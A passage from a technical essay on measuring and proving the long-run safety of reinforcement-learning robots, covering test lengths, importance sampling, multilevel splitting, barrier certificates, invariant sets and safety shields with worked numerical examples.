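Sixty-three million episodes contain $6.3\times10^{10}$ steps, the same number as 125 CRAX training runs. Tomilin and colleagues reached a million steps per second on the Goal task, and at that speed the test would take 17 hours on a single graphics processor. It would take about two days on the humanoid's Velocity task, which runs at 340,000 steps per second. A slow policy network could lengthen both times. Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second on the same hardware, so the test would take between five weeks and eight months there.

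A university laboratory could easily do this. Even the fleet's target would take only about a week on a hundred processors. The number of episodes is no longer the main obstacle, at least for tasks this simple to simulate.

The trouble is that all those episodes measure the failure rate in the simulator. Suppose a fraction $u$ of real episodes contain something the simulator leaves out, and the robot fails in those with probability $p_{\text{new}}$. If the simulator is accurate otherwise, the real failure probability is

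$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-u)\,p_{\text{sim}} + u\,p_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose $u$ is one in a million, so the example robot meets such a situation, say a child on a scooter, about once in five years of work. If it handles 95% of these situations correctly, the other 5% add $5\times10^{-8}$ to the failure probability, which is more than the allowance even if the robot never fails in simulation.

CRAX leaves out much more than that. Its Goal task has no people in it, and Tomilin and colleagues note that the physics engine doesn't yet support some types of rigid-body collision. Running more simulated episodes can't reveal what the simulation omits. Showing that the omissions are harmless requires observing the robot in real buildings, where the $3/n$ rule applies again.

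### How long a real test would take

A test with no failures must last $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.99 \approx 298$ years of normal work to show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk is below 1%. If the hazard is constant, showing a risk below 1% over any robot's planned lifetime takes about 298 lifetimes of testing. A hundred robots with a frozen policy could complete the 298 years in about three, but the people around them would be exposed to unproven machines throughout.

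Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made this calculation for self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

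Those 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume the cars cause no deaths during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Road tests can measure more common harms much sooner. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so under four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

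Aviation engineers faced this problem much earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that may fail with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is $10^{10}$ hours, so observing one failure would take on average over a million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000. By their classification, the example robot needs only "moderate reliability", about $3.4\times10^{-6}$ failures per hour. But if the target is a 1% yearly risk for a fleet of a thousand, each robot's failure rate must be as low as $3.4\times10^{-9}$ per hour, which they class as "ultrareliable".

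Butler and Finelli examined several ways around the test time, and two of these have close equivalents in reinforcement learning.

Developers could extrapolate from past improvement. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Nothing guarantees that the trend would continue at failure rates too low to measure. The same is true of a training curve on which constraint cost halves every few million steps.

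Developers could also combine several unreliable parts. Suppose the example robot's policy makes a dangerous move in one episode out of 10,000, and a backup controller misses one such move in 2,100. If the two fail independently, the combined failure rate is $4.8\times10^{-8}$, and an evaluator can measure each part's failure rate with modest tests. But the failures may not be independent, because a wet floor might cause both parts to fail at once.

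Butler and Finelli show how easily a test can miss correlated failures. In their example, three programs vote on each output, and each fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour. If they failed independently, two would fail together about $3\times10^{-10}$ times per hour. If the true rate of joint failure were $10^{-7}$ per hour, a hundred years of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing none. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Two networks trained in the same simulator seem at least as likely as those programs to fail on the same inputs.

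Speeding up the test is more promising now than it was in 1993. Butler and Finelli accepted that much faster testing would make some slow systems measurable, but thought this would rarely be true of real-time systems. A simulator running a million steps per second is 50,000 times faster than the example robot. At that speed, simulating $10^{10}$ hours would take 23 years on one processor or twelve weeks on a hundred. However, their life tests took place under actual operating conditions, and simulated tests do not.

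### Importance sampling

An evaluator can save episodes by running dangerous situations more often than they naturally occur and giving each failure less weight in return. This is importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is the natural probability of situation $x$ and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimate from $n$ episodes is

$$\hat p = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

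where $F_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as $Q$ is above zero for every situation in which a failure can naturally occur.

Suppose someone steps in front of the example robot on a wet floor in one episode out of 100,000, and the robot hits 10% of those people, so $p = 10^{-6}$. The evaluator stages the encounter in half of 1,000 episodes, so each staged episode has a weight of $10^{-5}/0.5$, or $2\times10^{-5}$. About 50 of them end in a collision, so the estimate is $50\times2\times10^{-5}/1{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, with a relative standard error of about 14%. Ordinary testing would need about 53 million episodes for the same precision.

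The saving depends on staging the right conditions. If the robot also fails on dry floors once in a million episodes, the true rate is twice the estimate, but the 500 ordinary episodes have only a 0.05% chance of including such a failure. Nearly every evaluator who ran this test would report half the true rate with a small margin of error. The rare evaluator who saw one dry-floor failure would give it a weight of 2, raising the estimate to 0.002. The estimates would still average out to the true rate over many runs, but an evaluator who runs the test once can't rely on that.

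Changing many steps in a run makes the weights worse, because the weight of the run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a disturbance naturally occurs with probability 0.01 per step and the evaluator raises this to 0.1. The average squared weight of one step under the test distribution is

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.1}+\frac{0.99^2}{0.9} = 1.09,$$

and for $k$ independent steps it is $1.09^k$. A common measure of how much information weighted runs contain, the effective sample size, is roughly $n$ divided by this number. A thousand runs are then worth about 420 ordinary ones if each has 10 steps, and less than one if each has 100. For 1,000 steps, the average squared weight is above $10^{37}$.

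### Dense learning for vehicle tests

Interfering rarely keeps the weights under control. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by training the traffic around a self-driving car. The other vehicles mostly behave like human drivers in recorded data. When a safety measure indicates that a crash is possible within about a second, a neural network sets the probability that one nearby vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. All other steps have a weight of 1.

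The network learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the crash estimate varies less. Crashes are so rare that ordinary training mostly processes uneventful driving, and noise obscures the few useful signals. Feng and colleagues therefore delete the uncritical steps from the training data and join the critical ones together, which is why they call the method dense. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned the task from the remaining steps but failed to learn it from the full data.

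In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from $1.58\times10^{-7}$ to $3.21\times10^{-3}$ per drive. After weighting, the estimates agreed with those from ordinary simulation. Reaching a precision of 30% took about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that natural traffic would require more than 20 million tests on either track.

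The accelerated test saves less driving when drives are long. On a three-lane highway, ordinary simulation needed 2,300 times as many tests as the accelerated method for 400-metre drives, but 940 times as many for 25-kilometre ones. Multiplying tests by distance gives about 40 million kilometres of ordinary simulation in both cases, compared with 18,000 kilometres of accelerated testing for the short drives and 45,000 for the long ones. This is probably partly because 91% of the long drives contained a critical moment, compared with 8% of the short ones, so more of them accumulated weights.

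A badly trained tester can also underestimate the crash rate. This happened when Feng and colleagues trained the network on data from its own current behaviour instead of a fixed data-collection policy. The traffic model varies only the other vehicles and the road layout, not the weather, for example, so the reported savings apply to crashes that those two factors can cause.

### Importance sampling on robots

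*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a simulated four-legged robot crossing ground with bumps and dips. At each step, a network scores 10,000 possible bumps by how likely they are to lead to failure, and the simulator chooses dangerous ones more often. Failures include falling, getting stuck and not reaching the end in time. With about 120,000 runs for each policy, the estimated failure rate was $3.58\times10^{-4}$ for the original policy and $1.47\times10^{-4}$ for the improved one.

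Ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 and 18 failures in the same number of runs, so it could still have estimated these rates. The rates are also far from the example robot's target. Each evaluation run lasts at most 30 steps, and if the hazard is constant, the better policy would fail about once in 200 stretches of 1,000 steps.

He and colleagues also tested a physical arm that puts a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated a failure rate of 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. Because the weights were uneven, the effective sample size was only 12.44. For comparison, 50 ordinary trials without a failure would have given an upper limit of 5.8%.

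The same network chooses the training scenarios, decides when a specialist policy takes over from the original, and selects the test conditions. If it wrongly scores some terrain as harmless, the robot may get little training on that terrain, have no specialist to handle it, and rarely meet it in the test. He and colleagues mix in 1% of uniformly chosen terrain, which keeps the estimate correct on average. But if all terrain types are equally common in nature, a type scored as harmless could appear in the test a hundred times less often than in nature, and each appearance would carry a weight of about 100.

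*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) partly addresses this problem with an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of samples. These bounds are more trustworthy than a margin of error computed only from the weights that happened to be sampled, but they apply only to situations the simulator can generate.

### Learning from weaker agents

These methods depend on identifying dangerous situations, and a policy that almost never fails provides few examples of them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, took examples from earlier in training, when the agent failed often. Their simulated humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000, so learning its dangerous starting positions from its own falls would have taken far more episodes than training it did.

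Their method works as follows:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, whether it ended in failure, how far training had progressed, and how much random exploration the agent was using.
2. Train a network $f$ on these records to predict the probability of failure from each starting condition.
3. To find a failure, draw many starting conditions at random, run the final agent from the one with the highest prediction, and repeat with new draws until it fails.
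4. To estimate the failure rate, draw starting conditions at random but keep each one only with probability $\sqrt{f}$. Run the agent from those, and weight each failure in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f}$.

The square root minimises the variance of the estimate. Keeping starts in proportion to $f$ itself would make failures from seemingly safe starts very rare in the test and give them huge weights.

The table compares this with random testing on the humanoid and on a simulated car that must not hit a wall. The search figures are medians over five agents.

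| Task | Random testing | Guided by $f$ | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash (car) | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Choosing episodes deliberately saves much less testing when estimating a failure rate than when searching for a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, whereas an estimate has to cover all the ways of failing. Finding a failure quickly doesn't imply a high failure rate. The humanoid fell within 33 well-chosen episodes, yet it was 99.999% reliable from ordinary starts. If a search finds no failures, the evaluator can't apply the $3/n$ rule, because the episodes weren't a random sample.

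The guided estimates also helped in choosing a policy. Out of 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training, 36 never fell during random testing, so random testing could not distinguish among them. Uesato and colleagues used $f$ to pick a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The method relies on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. The predictions have to rank the starting conditions roughly correctly, but their scale doesn't matter, since multiplying $f$ by a constant changes neither the search nor the estimate. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. That could easily happen with the example robot. Early in training it bumps into shelves, but once it learns to avoid them, its only remaining problem may be something like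 misjudging its position late in the day. An evaluator guided by the record of shelf collisions would then test the wrong starting conditions.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no weights and no record of past failures. It breaks a rare failure into a sequence of less rare steps towards it. For a collision with a person, the evaluator could track the time to collision, meaning the seconds until contact if robot and person both keep their present course. A collision has to pass through every level on the way down, so

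$$P(\text{collision}) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots P(L_5\mid L_4),$$

where $L_1$ is the event that the time to collision drops below 4 seconds at some point in the episode, and $L_5$ is contact.

The evaluator first runs 1,000 ordinary episodes and saves the full simulator state whenever a run first reaches $L_1$. The next 1,000 runs start from randomly chosen saved states and continue, with fresh randomness, until they reach $L_2$ or the episode ends. The evaluator saves the states that reached $L_2$, and so on. With some invented results:

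| Level | Runs started | Runs that reach it | Share | Estimated probability per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 s | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Below 2 s | 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Below 1 s | 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 | $6\times10^{-5}$ |
| Below 0.5 s | 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| Contact | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | $4.8\times10^{-8}$ |

Five thousand runs, most of them only partial episodes, have produced an estimate equal to the robot's target rate. If the runs were all independent, the relative standard error would be

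$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{1-s_i}{1{,}000\,s_i}} \approx 39\%,$$

where $s_i$ is the share of runs that reach level $i$. Ordinary testing would need about 140 million episodes for that precision. The real error is larger, since many of the later runs descend from the same few saved states. Repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the answers gives a more honest figure.

Splitting needs a measure that changes gradually as danger approaches. Uesato and colleagues decided against subset simulation, a related technique, because their tests produced only a pass or a fail, with no intermediate levels. Splitting also needs randomness in the simulation after the saved state, or every copy repeats the same run.

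The method can't reliably estimate failures that skip the levels. Suppose that in one episode out of a million, someone steps out from behind a door into the robot's path and the robot hits them. The time to collision falls from a safe value to almost zero in a single step. The true failure rate is then about 22 times the estimate, but the 5,000 runs have at most a 0.5% chance of including such an event. As with the dry floor, the estimate looks precise but is wrong. An evaluator can partly guard against this by repeating the procedure with a different measure, such as the robot's uncertainty about its position, and checking whether the estimates agree.

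### Failures that take longer than the run

Importance sampling, splitting and guided search estimate the chance of failure only within runs of the chosen length, however efficient they are. In a 1,000-step test of the vehicle on the slope, all three would find no crash, because the crash happens about 400 steps after the test ends. The published efficiency gains mostly come from short runs, such as the four-legged robot's 30 steps or the car's 400 metres.

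As runs get longer, step-by-step importance sampling soon produces extreme weights unless the evaluator interferes at only a few moments. Choosing dangerous starting conditions, as Uesato and colleagues did, can also lose its advantage, because the influence of the start may fade over a whole working day until the robot is about equally likely to fail from any of them. The prediction $f$ is then nearly constant, and the weighted test is almost the same as random testing. Saved states from late in long runs would be better starting conditions, because the differences between them still affect the chance of failure.

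Splitting probably works best for slow failures, because each saved state keeps everything that has built up during the run, and the evaluator can define the levels by the slowly changing quantity. For the example robot, the levels could be position errors of 5, 10, 20 and 40 centimetres, with no time limit until the end of the day. But the evaluator has to know which quantity to track. Few people would have thought to track the swimmer's drifting angle before Wan and colleagues' long runs revealed it.

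## Using proofs that hold without a time limit

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover every future step, but many proofs in safe reinforcement learning cover only a fixed number. A proof that the example robot will stay safe for 1,000 steps with probability 0.99 gives no guarantee for step 1,001 or later. If the proof instead shows that the robot will stay safe forever with probability 0.99, its lifetime risk is at most 1%, however long the owner keeps it.

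### Bounds that run out

Both kinds of proof often use a barrier function, which gives every state $x$ a danger score $B(x)$. The score is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Let $\eta$ be the highest score among the starting states, and $c$ the most that the score can rise, on average, in one step from any safe state. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, give the standard result for a run of $H$ steps:

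$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge 1-\eta-cH.$$

If we freeze the score at the moment of any failure, its expected value after $H$ steps is at most $\eta+cH$. A failed run has a score of at least 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of failure within $H$ steps is also at most $\eta+cH$.

Suppose engineers find a barrier function for the example robot with $\eta$ close to zero and $c = 10^{-6}$. The guaranteed probability of safety is 99.9% for a 1,000-step episode, 42% for a working day, and zero after a million steps, or about 14 hours. In general, the guarantee falls to zero near $H = 1/c$, even if the robot's actual probability of safety is higher. For example, with a true hazard rate of $10^{-6}$ per step, 37% of robots would survive a million steps. To guarantee a yearly risk of at most 1%, $c$ would have to be about $4.8\times10^{-11}$.

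Laurenti and Lahijanian show how loose these bounds can be with the example of a point on a line. At every step, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the point, which starts within 0.25 of zero and fails if it gets further than 1 from zero. The true probability of the point not failing within ten steps is 0.988, but the best barrier function in their comparison guaranteed only 0.839.

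The bound is loose because $c$ describes the worst state, and the formula adds it at every step wherever the point is. For example, with a score of 0 inside the limits and 1 outside, a point at the edge has a 50% chance of leaving, so $c$ is 0.5 and the guarantee falls to zero after two steps. Dividing the line into cells 0.02 wide and calculating the worst case for each cell gave a much better guarantee of 0.975. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

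### Barrier certificates and Ville's inequality

If the score never rises on average, $c$ is zero, $H$ drops out of the formula and the guarantee holds for ever. A function with this property is a barrier certificate, and the result is Ville's inequality:

$$P\left(B(x_t)\ge1 \text{ for some } t\ge0\right)\le B(x_0).$$

Ville's inequality extends Markov's probability bound from the score at one moment to the highest score the run ever reaches. The frozen-score argument proves it by showing that the risk of failure by step $H$ is at most $B(x_0)$ for every $H$.

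Suppose the example robot works near an open stairwell. In each step it moves 10 centimetres away from the stairs with probability 0.7, or 10 centimetres towards them with probability 0.3. When it is $n$ moves from the edge, let its score be $(3/7)^n$. The score is 1 at the edge, and its expected value after the next step is

$$0.7\left(\tfrac37\right)^{n+1}+0.3\left(\tfrac37\right)^{n-1}=(0.3+0.7)\left(\tfrac37\right)^{n}=\left(\tfrac37\right)^{n},$$

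so it doesn't rise on average. If the robot starts 2 metres away, or 20 moves, its chance of ever falling down the stairs is at most $4.4\times10^{-8}$.

This works only because the floor is endless and the robot can keep drifting away. If there is a wall 2 metres from the stairs, a robot at the wall stays where it is when it tries to move further back. Its score there can only stay the same or rise, which makes $c$ about $1.7\times10^{-8}$. The bound no longer guarantees anything after 57 million steps, or 99 working days.

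No barrier function could guarantee that the robot will never fall. Twenty moves in a row towards the stairs are enough to make it fall from anywhere on the floor, and given enough time that will happen. On average, the robot lasts about 174 working days before it falls.

### Why endless safety needs an invariant set

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that the walled floor is typical. They describe the system's motion as

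$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,d_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a random disturbance, such as wheel slip. For a trained robot, $f$ would combine the physics with the policy. Their theorem assumes that $f$ is continuous and that the safe set $X$ is compact, meaning bounded and including its boundary. The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution on a compact set $D$, and every part of $D$, however small, has some chance of occurring.

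Under these assumptions, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe for ever if and only if $X$ contains a robust invariant set. This is a non-empty set $S$ that no disturbance in $D$, however unlikely, can push the system out of:

$$f(x,d)\in S \quad\text{for every } x\in S \text{ and } d\in D.$$

One direction is immediate, since a system that starts in $S$ never leaves it. For the other direction, let $V(x)$ be the probability of staying safe forever from state $x$, and suppose it is positive somewhere. Wu and colleagues show that $V$ then has a maximum $m$ at some state in $X$, a step that requires $X$ to be compact. On the endless floor, $V$ approaches 1 as the robot gets further from the stairs but never reaches a maximum.

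Let $S$ be the set of states where $V = m$. The value of a state in $S$ is the average of $V$ over the possible next states, counting unsafe states as zero. None of those values exceeds $m$, so their average can equal $m$ only if the next state is also in $S$ with probability 1. A system that starts in $S$ therefore stays in $S$ with probability 1.

We still have to rule out rare disturbances that lead out of $S$. If one disturbance in $D$ did, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would too, and together they would have positive probability. That contradicts the previous step, so no disturbance in $D$ leads out of $S$.

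A system that starts in $S$ is certain to stay safe. The proof therefore implies that the best possible chance of staying safe forever is either 1 or 0, except for starting states outside $S$ from which the system may or may not reach it. If no invariant set exists, the system eventually fails from every starting state, and the long-run survival factor that EigenSafe estimates is below 1.

### Certifying endless safety from samples

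Wu and colleagues use the theorem to split the certification into two parts. They first look for an invariant set by searching for a function $v$ that is negative outside the safe set and satisfies

$$v(f(x,d))\ge\gamma v(x) \quad\text{for every safe } x \text{ and every } d\in D,$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $v$ is at least zero now, it will be at least zero after the next step, so the states with $v\ge0$ form an invariant set. This calculation needs the range of the disturbances but not their probabilities.

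They then certify that the system can reach $S$ from outside. For this they use a second function, $h$, which is at most zero in unsafe states and should grow by a factor $g>1$ at each step until the system enters $S$. Since $h$ has a maximum, $h_{\max}$, it can't keep growing. A system that starts with $h\ge h_0>0$ must therefore reach $S$ within

$$K=\left\lfloor\log_g\frac{h_{\max}}{h_0}\right\rfloor+1$$

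steps, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Demanding this growth under every possible disturbance often certifies few extra states or none. Wu and colleagues demand it only for $M$ recorded disturbances, where

$$M\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+m\right)$$

and $m$ is the number of adjustable coefficients in $h$. With confidence $1-\delta$, each step then has a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ of producing the required growth. The system reaches $S$ safely, and so stays safe for ever, with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^K$. For $\epsilon=0.03$, $\delta=0.001$ and 15 coefficients, about 1,500 samples are enough.

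The exponent $K$ counts only the steps needed to reach the invariant set, so the guarantee doesn't weaken afterwards. In their first example, a point moves inside a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies its distance $r$ from the centre by

$$\left|0.5+(0.4+r^2)\,d\right|, \qquad -1\le d\le1.$$

The largest possible factor is $0.9+r^2$, which can't push the point outwards if $r^2\le0.1$. The invariant set is therefore a smaller disc with 10% of the area. For a point starting at $r=0.45$, the method guarantees a 0.94 probability of staying safe forever. Under an earlier finite-time method with the same 3% allowance per step, the guaranteed probability of safety is below 0.05 after 100 steps.

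The table gives results for three of their nine test systems, as shares of the safe set and averaged over three repeats.

| System | Invariant set | Certified with probability at least 0.8 | Certified with probability at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a disc | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Two interacting species | 67% | 89% | 92% |
| Six-dimensional system | 6.5% | 19% | 73% |

If the example robot met all the assumptions and needed 15 steps to reach an invariant set, limiting its lifetime risk to 1% would take about 65,000 recorded disturbances. A test without a model needed 63 million clean episodes to show a yearly risk of 1%. The proof needs less data because most of its guarantee comes from the model and the invariant set. More samples put more conditions on $h$, so the certified region may shrink.

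A wrong model can invalidate the certificate. If the disturbances in the disc example reached 1.2 instead of 1, the invariant set would shrink from 10% of the disc to under 2%. At 1.25, only the centre point would remain. Samples would almost never reveal the mistake, because the disturbances cluster around zero and even 0.5 is about seven standard deviations away. The 99.9% confidence accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, but not for an error in $f$ or in the assumed disturbance range.

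### When noise has no limit

Engineers often model noise as Gaussian, which has no largest possible value. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that if such noise acts directly on the state at every step, the system can leave any bounded region, and its probability of staying safe forever is zero.

A robot can be safe enough to use even if it is certain to fail eventually. Suppose the example robot's sideways error is an independent Gaussian draw at every step, and the robot hits something when the error exceeds its margin.

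| Margin in standard deviations | Chance of failure per step | Risk in a day | Risk in a year | Risk over an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5.7\times10^{-7}$ | 28% | ≈100% | 100% |
| 6 | $2.0\times10^{-9}$ | 0.11% | 34% | 100% |
| 7 | $2.6\times10^{-12}$ | 0.00015% | 0.054% | 100% |

For such a robot, the realistic target is a risk over a stated mission length, or a hazard rate. An invariant set can still help. Engineers could set a cut-off for the noise at seven standard deviations, prove that the robot stays safe indefinitely if the noise stays within it, and add the probability that the noise exceeds it during the mission. By the union bound, this adds at most 0.054 percentage points to the yearly risk.

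Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, calculate in advance how likely the system is to stay safe over a given period from each state. Their controller then restricts each action to keep this probability within the required range. It is fast because it has to check only the immediate future. To limit lifetime risk, the period should end at a fixed retirement date instead of moving forward as the robot works.

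A system can sometimes stay safe indefinitely even when its noise is unbounded. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) consider a system whose expected squared distance from its target shrinks by a factor $\rho<1$ at each step. By Markov's inequality, the chance of being outside the safe set shrinks at least as fast, so its sum over all future steps is finite and can be small. The expected squared distance can shrink this way if the noise is proportional to the distance from the target or fades over time. Neither seems likely for the example robot, whose wheels keep slipping for as long as it works.

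### Shields with a backup plan

A shield can keep the agent inside an invariant set while it runs. Finding a large enough set is difficult because direct calculation becomes impractical as the number of state dimensions grows. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids that calculation by using a backup policy.

The method starts with a small region around a resting point, where a simple controller can provably keep the system forever. It then trains a backup policy to bring the system to this region quickly from as many states as possible. A state belongs to the larger invariant set if a simulation of the backup policy starting there reaches the small region within a fixed time and stays safe along the way. When the main agent proposes an action, a final layer of the network changes the action only as much as needed to keep the system within the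 larger set.

The simulation covers only a short time, but the guarantee has no time limit because every permitted action leaves a working backup policy available. The backup policy needs no proof, since the simulation checks what it does from each state. In tests on lane-keeping and a simulated quadrotor with ten state dimensions, the trained policies were safe in 100% of runs and outperformed every baseline.

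For the example robot, the backup could be braking to a halt. Stopping must be harmless, and it isn't if the robot blocks a fire exit.

Yun and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known and contain no randomness. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and braking in the model slows it by 1 metre per second each second. The shield then lets it get as close as 2 metres to a shelf before braking. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot would hit the shelf at 1.4 metres per second, even though the shield had approved every step up to that point.

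### Choosing only among safe controllers

In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a shield by giving the agent only safe options. At each decision, the agent flying their simulated quadcopter picks a controller from a table instead of setting the thrust itself. For each controller, Tsai and colleagues prove that the errors in position and movement stay within a bounded region. In principle, even random choices should then be safe.

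The trained policy, two partly random versions and a fully random one were tested for 40 flights of ten seconds each, and none violated a limit. Training affected only performance. The trained policy changed controllers about 27 times per flight, compared with 987 times for the fully random one, and earned a higher reward.

Forty flights without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 7% per flight, so the case for long-term safety depends on the proof. The proof has a gap because each controller has its own invariant region. A state inside one region can lie outside another, so switching controllers at the wrong moment could take the quadcopter out of both. Tsai and colleagues make the agent keep each controller for a minimum number of steps, which probably helps, but a complete proof would need a single region that is invariant under all the controllers.

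The controllers also rely on a model of the vehicle to cancel forces such as gravity. If the quadcopter picked up a load, the cancellation would be wrong, and the leftover force would be a disturbance that the proof doesn't include.

### SPoRt's certified bound

Cloete and colleagues do without a model in SPoRt by starting from a base policy that tests have shown to be fairly safe. They then train a new policy to do the task better, but no action may be more than $\alpha$ times as likely under the new policy as under the base policy. Over an episode of at most $T$ steps, any failing run is then at most $\alpha^T$ times as likely as before, so

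$$\epsilon_{\text{task}}=\epsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T$$

is an upper limit on the new policy's failure probability, available before anyone trains or runs it.

Cloete and colleagues tested the bound on a Safety-Gymnasium robot, where about 10,000 episodes gave a limit of 0.009 for the base policy. To keep $T$ small, they reduced the maximum episode length from 100 steps to 21 and made the robot act a tenth as often as usual. Even so, the bound reached 1 at an $\alpha$ of about 1.25. At 1.12 the bound was 0.1, and the robot reached its goal 2% sooner. The bound was very loose, since limits calculated from test runs of the new policies stayed near 0.025 across this range.

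Over longer episodes, the policy can barely change from the base policy. With the same base failure rate, keeping the bound at 0.1 requires $\alpha$ to be at most 1.0024 for 1,000 steps and 1.000004 for the example robot's working day. The base policy would also need a failure rate of 0.009 over a whole day, which takes day-long tests to establish.

SPoRt has no model that could be wrong, but its guarantee assumes that the environment has not changed since the tests. Cloete and colleagues extend the bound to changed environments, but the effect of the change compounds with each step in the same way. If a worn wheel made some movements 1% more likely at each step, the bound would grow by a factor of 1.2 over 21 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000. If the change made a previously impossible movement possible, there would be no bound at all, as with starting states that a reset never produces.

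### Limiting lifetime risk directly

Cordiano and colleagues put the lifetime requirement into the control problem itself: the system must stay safe for ever with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. They add a memory variable $\xi_t$, which is 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on. The difference $\psi_t=\xi_{t-1}-\xi_t$ is then 1 only at the step of the first violation. For a system that starts safe,

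$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\psi_t\right]=P(\text{a violation ever occurs})\le\epsilon.$$

The sum is exact, so it avoids the looseness of the union bound. It also has no discount factor, unlike the survival constraint in stochastic decision horizons, so late failures count in full. Ordinary running costs are still discounted, and another variable tracks their current weight.

The algorithm sets a penalty for the first violation, finds the best policy for that penalty and calculates its lifetime risk. It then raises the penalty if the risk is above the limit $\epsilon$ and lowers it if the risk is below. Cordiano and colleagues prove that, when the limit is achievable, the algorithm arrives at a policy that meets it with the lowest running cost. When no policy can meet the limit, the penalty grows without end. That would happen for the example robot with unlimited Gaussian noise,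 because its risk over an endless run is 100% under any policy.

Applying this to a real robot requires care because each round of the calculation extends only one step further ahead. After 1,000 rounds, it has counted violations only in the first 1,000 steps. Accounting for a slowly developing failure would take many more rounds. For systems with continuous states, a neural network also has to approximate values that are exact in the proof, and its errors could push the true risk above $\epsilon$.

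The method needs the probabilities of the disturbances as well as the dynamics, and the risk of a rare failure is extremely sensitive to those probabilities. If the example robot's noise were 17% larger than in the model, a margin calculated as seven standard deviations would be only six. The robot's yearly risk of failure would be 34%, but the planner would still calculate 0.054%.

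## Updating the risk estimate during deployment

If the real noise is 17% larger than in the model, the error will eventually show up when robots work in real buildings. Deployed robots face conditions that no benchmark includes, such as real people, months without a reset and worn parts. Each hour without an incident is also some evidence that the next hour will be safe.

The owner wants a long safe record before letting the robot work among people, but the robot can build that record only by working among people. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) analyses the usual solution, in which modest initial confidence justifies a short period of operation, and a clean record then justifies more. The paper considers how likely the next stage is to pass without a mishap, which takes much less evidence to assess than whether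 the failure rate is below some very low target.

### What a clean record predicts

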